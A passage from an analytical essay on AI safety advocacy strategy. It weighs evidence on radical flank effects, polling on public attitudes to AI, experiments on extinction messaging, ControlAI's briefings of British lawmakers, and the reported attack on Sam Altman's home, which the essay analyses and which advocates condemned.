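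The United Nations climate summit was going on at the same time and could explain that rise. Better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth more. But the association is tiny. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points of extra support, and average awareness rose by only 0.21 points. Even if the association is entirely causal, greater awareness explains only about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point average rise in support. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies. If anything, they became slightly less supportive, though this could be chance.

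The climate campaigner Bill McKibben is a closer parallel to MIRI, since both his demand and his language were radical. In 2012 he called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" and launched a campaign for universities to sell their shares in it. Todd Schifeling and Andy Hoffman analysed about 42,000 articles from 300 newspapers between 2011 and 2015 to map how central each issue was to the climate debate. University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* reports that the carbon tax's centrality score rose by 134 per cent. Few universities had sold their shares, but a milder policy that McKibben wasn't campaigning for had become more prominent.

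Schifeling and Hoffman could not observe the same years without McKibben, so other events may have pushed the carbon tax into the news. Its prominence also doesn't show that people supported it, since newspapers cover policies that people are attacking too. Still, this is the best evidence that a radical demand can widen a debate without radical tactics. There may be a limit, because the researchers wrote in The Conversation that Naomi Klein's more extreme calls to "shred capitalism" had far less effect.

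Research on the subject began with the civil rights movement. Herbert Haines, the sociologist who introduced the term "radical flank effect" in 1984, challenged the belief that Black radicals had caused a white backlash against moderates. His later book, which Morgan (1990) reviewed in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, traced the outside income of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970. Donations to the moderate groups rose as more radical ones emerged, while the income of the two most radical groups fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money. His data are consistent with a positive effect but don't establish one, because 46 per cent of the income data was missing or estimated and donors in the 1960s had many other reasons to give to civil rights groups.

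### Whether audiences can tell the groups apart

Contrast and association can both be real if they happen to different people. Take some invented numbers. A share *d* of an audience can tell the radicals from the moderates, and these people warm to the moderates by 4 points on a 100-point scale. Everyone else lumps the groups together and cools towards the moderates by 6 points. The average change in support is then

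4*d* − 6(1 − *d*) = 10*d* − 6.

This is zero when *d* is 0.6, so the radicals help only if more than 60 per cent of the audience can tell the groups apart. If 80 per cent can, the moderates gain 2 points, and if only 40 per cent can, they lose 2.

Experiments like Simpson's push *d* close to 100 per cent, but real campaigns may fall far short of that. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, asked an unrepresentative sample of 250 people about Just Stop Oil in July 2023. Although 83 per cent had heard of the group, only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted, an end to new oil and gas licences. People who don't know what a radical group wants can hardly compare its demands with a moderate group's.

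Opponents have a reason to keep *d* low. Grant Shapps, then Britain's energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", and the government used the group to justify issuing new licences. Moderates can raise *d* by disowning radicals in public. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) cites research on the Texas women's movement, in which moderates gained a hearing from politicians this way. A drawback of a united front among AI safety groups is that it makes them harder to tell apart.

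The answer probably varies by audience. A congressional aide who works on AI every day knows that MIRI and Anthropic want different things, and may well treat an Anthropic proposal as the moderate option. Most voters won't know this and may lump the groups together. That hurts the moderates only where people dislike the radicals, so the effect depends heavily on whether the public finds a halt to AI development frightening or sensible.

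### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Moderates have most to fear from being associated with violence. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years.

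PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in the field also quickly condemned it. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, over remarks alone. It did so a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

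Some outsiders cheered the attack on social media, and Transformer compared their reaction to the popularity of Luigi Mangione after the killing of a health insurance executive. Such comments don't show what the wider public thinks, much less what lawmakers think, and they don't show that the attack helped anyone's policy.

An attack can also make a radical group look moderate. PauseAI's demand is radical, but the group is peaceful and looks restrained beside a firebombing. Simpson's experiments suggest that it would gain from the comparison. But it would gain only among people who see it as separate from the attacker, and the attacker's messages on PauseAI's server make that harder. In the worked example, if violence doubles the loss among people who lump the groups together from 6 points to 12, the moderates benefit only if more than 75 per cent of people can tell the groups apart.

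Research on armed movements doesn't suggest that they help nonviolent ones. Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or win independence. Of those with an armed group fighting at the same time, 46 per cent succeeded, compared with 60 per cent of the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. After allowing for population, campaigns with an armed flank drew about 50,000 participants on average at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for the others. Violence may have kept people away, or movements that failed to attract people may have turned to violence.

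Those campaigns faced mostly undemocratic governments, and sustained armed struggle is very different from one man with a petrol bomb. Chenoweth and Schock cite a study of the American anti-abortion movement, which is closer to the AI case. In that movement, moderate groups could benefit from other groups' extreme rhetoric, but once those groups used violence, the moderates had to distance themselves to avoid losing support. PauseAI's quick condemnation is consistent with what happened there.

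### Coalitions with other critics of AI

Transformer argued that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about extinction before building a broad political movement to channel their anger. Climate activists have described existential stakes for decades without a comparable rise in violence against oil executives, which suggests that alarm alone doesn't radicalise many people. But the suspect had long posted in a peaceful campaign group's chat, so the lack of an outlet doesn't explain much in his case.

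Advocates have better reasons to want a coalition. A rally outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that hundreds of protesters will turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, but not over extinction. He thinks AI safety advocates can't match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with people who care about those issues. Sherman, whose main concern is extinction, calls those issues "side roads" to the same destination.

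Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects a populist movement to eventually drop its focus on extinction. Child safety rules and local bans on data centres can attract popular support without reducing the risk of catastrophe. He also thinks the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate anyway, and that whoever organises in large numbers will shape the result.

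One critic of such alliances, writing in an online discussion, said their objection depends on the policy being sought. The critic favours an international pause and a ban on private individuals owning more than eight AI chips. They argue that politicians would accept such measures only if they understood how dangerous superintelligence could be, so time spent on present-day harms is mostly a distraction. They would feel differently about a policy that was already politically feasible, would substantially reduce the danger and just needed more votes.

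A parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about extinction can both back outside testing of models without agreeing on why. Someone who opposes a data centre behind a school may even welcome a halt. But a worldwide halt needs a deal with China and years of enforcement, and opposing a local data centre gives a voter little reason to make sacrifices for either.

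## How do the public and lawmakers respond to blunt warnings?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent called the pace too quick and 8 per cent too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) called it too quick.

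Other surveys have found that more Americans are negative than positive about AI, though the gap varies with the question. Pew Research Center asks how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026) and Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* report opinions on AI's effects on society. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes a University of Pennsylvania survey about the next ten years.

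| Survey | Subject | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Expected effects on society | 47% | 16% |
| University of Pennsylvania, in The Brighter Side of News | Expected effects on the US over ten years | 42% | 17% |
| Ipsos | Effects on society today | 35% | 10% |

None of these four questions mentions extinction, so someone worried only about jobs could answer all of them negatively. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose biggest concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job.

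### Agreement without priority

It is also hard to tell from these polls what people would give up. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important goal for the government. But about as many said the same of protecting workers, and most said it of economic growth. Respondents didn't have to choose between these goals, as they might if frontier development were halted.

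In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, thinks this urgency is the main thing missing. He believes the US government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand people have the expertise and a handful of factories make the chips. He therefore urges worried readers to speak candidly to friends and family and to contact their representatives. He slightly overstates the polling when he writes that large majorities think AI is advancing "dangerously fast". AP-NORC, whose poll he relies on, asked only whether it was advancing too fast.

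The polls can't show which message people were responding to, either. In the weeks before the AP-NORC interviews, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) told people to distrust the "self-interested billionaires" but believe them about the danger. A respondent who was worried by the end of September might have listened to Amodei, his critics or neither.

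In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, a period in which ChatGPT became popular and the pause letter and the extinction statement came out. Advocates' warnings grew louder and more frequent over the next three years, but in June 2026 the figure was 52 per cent again. Pew asks about daily life, so people may have grown more afraid of superintelligence without changing their answer. Even so, the trend gives no sign that the later campaigns made people more uneasy about AI in general.

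Attitudes did worsen in another survey, by Gallup and Bentley University. Nearly four in ten adults said in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Gallup saw the sharpest change among young adults, who had become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs, among other things. Anxiety about work could explain these results at least as well as fear of extinction.

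### Experiments on the extinction message

Researchers who work on AI's present harms, such as biased software and surveillance, have long complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of immediate harm or a benefit, and asked how much various risks worried them. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms.

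This is good evidence against one common objection to blunt warnings, at least shortly after someone reads a headline. It is weaker evidence about what moves people to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that warning of extinction works with parliamentarians but is the wrong way to get voters to organise, sign petitions and write letters. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern rather than action, so their results neither support nor refute that claim.

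A study at Harvard University tested a much longer and blunter message. In March 2026 Soares gave a public talk there about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes before the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand, for example that language models might understand human values better than older kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

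In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave the event's audience the same survey before and after. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

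That makes the change sound larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times. The less people had known about the subject beforehand, the more likely they were to raise their estimate:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change, in percentage points |
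|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The expert row amounts to two people out of ten, so it may mean nothing. The rest of the pattern could arise because newcomers were hearing good arguments for the first time, or because they drifted towards the views of whoever was speaking. To distinguish these explanations, Kestin and Soares would have needed a second audience that listened to an optimist for an hour.

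The audience was also unusually worried about AI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, the median answer to nearly the same question was 5 per cent, a tenth of the Harvard audience's starting figure. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of the audience agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70 per cent of US voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to attend a talk with that title are probably easier to alarm than most.

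Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and accept that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. They surveyed the audience at the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. They asked about the danger but not about what to do, so someone whose answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent might now support a worldwide halt or might just be more frightened.

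Advocates most need an experiment that gives people the same warning about AI with different demands, or the same demand in different tones, but none appears to have been published. Simpson and colleagues' experiments on animal rights and climate groups separated the effects of demands from those of tactics, but nobody seems to have repeated them with MIRI and a group that wants safety audits.

### The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

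Before Soares and Yudkowsky published their book in September 2025, Soares pointed to its advance praise as a sign that courage works. The praise shows that some respected people will attach their names to a very blunt warning, which some advocates had doubted. But it doesn't show how a typical official or reader would react, because authors and publishers choose whom to ask, people who dislike a book usually decline, and nobody prints the refusals.

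Reviewers who already worried about AI were divided. Shlegeris, the defender of moderate work, wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025) that the first two parts were the best available explanation of the basic danger for a general audience. He wasn't persuaded that everyone would die and thought the recommendations were poor, but he would still give the book to a lay reader. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, called the book disappointing. He thought it relied on a weak analogy with evolution and an unstated assumption that AI would improve in a sudden leap.

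One advocate later complained in an online discussion that reactions of this kind had wasted the book's momentum. The advocate wrote that the title was the sort of line that gets attention, but that the AI safety community then "watered it down" by saying that things weren't so simple and describing scenarios that turn out fine. In the advocate's view, most people concluded that the subject was complicated and probably less worrying than it had seemed. The advocate had received nine emails about AI safety that week, averaging 2,699 words each, and wanted everyone to join in saying that the danger was terrifying, then add the caveats once the public was paying attention.

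The advocate is surely right that few voters will read ten pages. But there is no evidence that the caveats reduced the book's audience, and few people outside the field are likely to have seen what Shlegeris or MacAskill thought of it. At Harvard, newcomers listened to Kestin's objections for half an hour and still moved towards Soares's view, though they might have moved further without them.

The two-stage plan also has a problem that better timing can't fix. Shlegeris and MacAskill don't believe the claim in the title of the movement's most famous book, so they could have publicly supported it only by hiding their view. That would conflict with Soares's own idea of courage, which is to name the problem you actually see. A movement that asks its members to be candid has to accept that some of them will say the book is wrong.

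### ControlAI and the British lawmakers

Gabriel Alfour, who had accused moderates of lying in 2023, later designed ControlAI's campaign to brief lawmakers directly about extinction. Policy experts had warned him that politicians couldn't hear about such things, and some had advised him to talk about current issues instead. But Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them backed its campaign. ControlAI did this with a team of three, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

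Those 112 lawmakers signed a short text noting that Nobel laureates and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The lawmakers accepted a blunt claim attached to a fairly moderate request, so their signatures are evidence that an advocate can mention extinction in Parliament and still get a hearing, but not that lawmakers would support a halt.

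One critic counted about 35 members of the House of Commons on the list, or roughly 5 per cent of the chamber's 650 seats. The other signatories sat in the House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. For comparison, the critic found that 33 members of the Commons had signed a motion that February about the risks of AI chatbots. The critic also looked up five people from the list at random. One had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence, while the other four had said nothing about AI or had talked about deepfakes and data centres.

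Alfour's defenders answered that the critic had judged the campaign by the wrong standard. The experts had predicted that lawmakers would refuse to listen, and they were wrong. ControlAI also credited the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one about extinction and one about a possible moratorium on superintelligence. The critic gave the debates little weight because the Lords debate several subjects every working day, but conceded that advice to campaign on deepfakes had been bad. The critic was still unsure whether ControlAI had achieved more than groups asking for better model testing or more money for Britain's AI Security Institute.

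ControlAI has disproved the claim that advocates can't mention extinction, which had shaped how many organisations behaved. Its success rate of 112 out of 150 is less impressive than it looks, because ControlAI finds politicians through cold emails and those who agree to meet are likely to be the most receptive. No one briefed a similar group of lawmakers with a milder message, so the signatures can't show that blunt warnings work better than cautious ones.

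Signing also requires little of a lawmaker. Another commenter wrote that lawmakers only need to know about an issue to make a gesture, but have to be convinced before they back a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. Alfour thinks persuasion is the easiest step, because lawmakers naturally care about staying alive once they hear the argument. His campaign has tested this by asking for signatures, and he wrote that it was only now moving on to action.

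### Have policymakers heard the argument?

Alfour believes that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. If he is right, advocates should worry much more about reaching policymakers than about giving them a consistent message. Even a clumsy first briefing is better than none, and a lawmaker who has heard from nobody can't be confused by the differences between MIRI and Anthropic.

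His evidence is what lawmakers told ControlAI in meetings. It is useful because few people have held so many of these meetings, but it isn't a survey, and it describes Britain up to February 2026. His account was probably already less true of Washington, where senators were negotiating over the power to block unsafe models by September. After a year in which company heads have called for a slowdown on the evening news, the number of politicians who have heard no warning must be falling everywhere. As it falls, the argument for reach gets weaker, because someone who has already heard one warning will compare the next one with it.

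No study appears to have measured whether that comparison confuses people. McQue's guide for National Public Radio called the debate confusing in its headline, but that was a journalist's judgement. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing some people three groups that make the same request and others three groups that make different requests. They could then ask everyone how serious the danger is, what the groups want and whether they would write to their representative.

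There is little evidence so far. Just Stop Oil had a single demand and repeated it constantly, yet hardly anyone in Berglund's small sample could say what it was. Repeating one demand apparently doesn't guarantee that people will take it in.

By contrast, a training programme for online influencers called Plz Don't Kill Us gave dozens of creators very little direction on what to say and told them they needn't post about AI at all. The journalist Celia Ford found that the message that AI will kill everyone still dominated, including on protest posters that read "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE". A critic of the programme objected that its organisers measured success in views per dollar and hadn't designed it to end in a political request. The creators hardly needed a script to agree on the danger, but they would have needed one to agree on what viewers should demand.

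### Katja Grace's disagreements with her colleagues

Some people in AI safety would prefer not to involve the public. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) described three points on which she kept disagreeing with colleagues as she tried to tell the public about the harms of unchecked AI development.

She first argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure nobody stops AI too much. Her colleagues worry about getting regulation exactly right, but she thinks bad regulation will very often just slow AI down, which she would welcome. Her view is plausible for clumsy paperwork rules, but less so for the partial pause Karnofsky feared, which might eventually speed AI up.

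She also thinks there is little risk that a halt would last extremely long. She compares people who refuse to stop for fear of never restarting to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, future people are unlikely to forget about it.

Third, she thinks that getting the public involved is "not very dangerous". Some of her colleagues seem to imagine the public as a "wild and crazy god" that might do anything once woken. Polls mostly support her view. Far more Americans want AI to go slower than faster, and neither party has a clear lead in public trust on the issue. In an AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans. An aroused public is more likely to disappoint by settling for rules about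 chatbots and data centres, as Leicht expects.

Two weeks later, Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposed a membership group called Firebell. People would join by endorsing one statement, which would call AI a grave danger to humanity and the present situation an emergency. Grace hadn't settled the wording, but she wanted a single simple statement partly to limit "message drift". Members would then "make noise" in whatever way and tone they liked, such as by raising the subject at Thanksgiving, writing to politicians, or ringing bells across a city at eight every evening. Under the draft plan, members would spread the warning but wouldn't have to back any particular policy.
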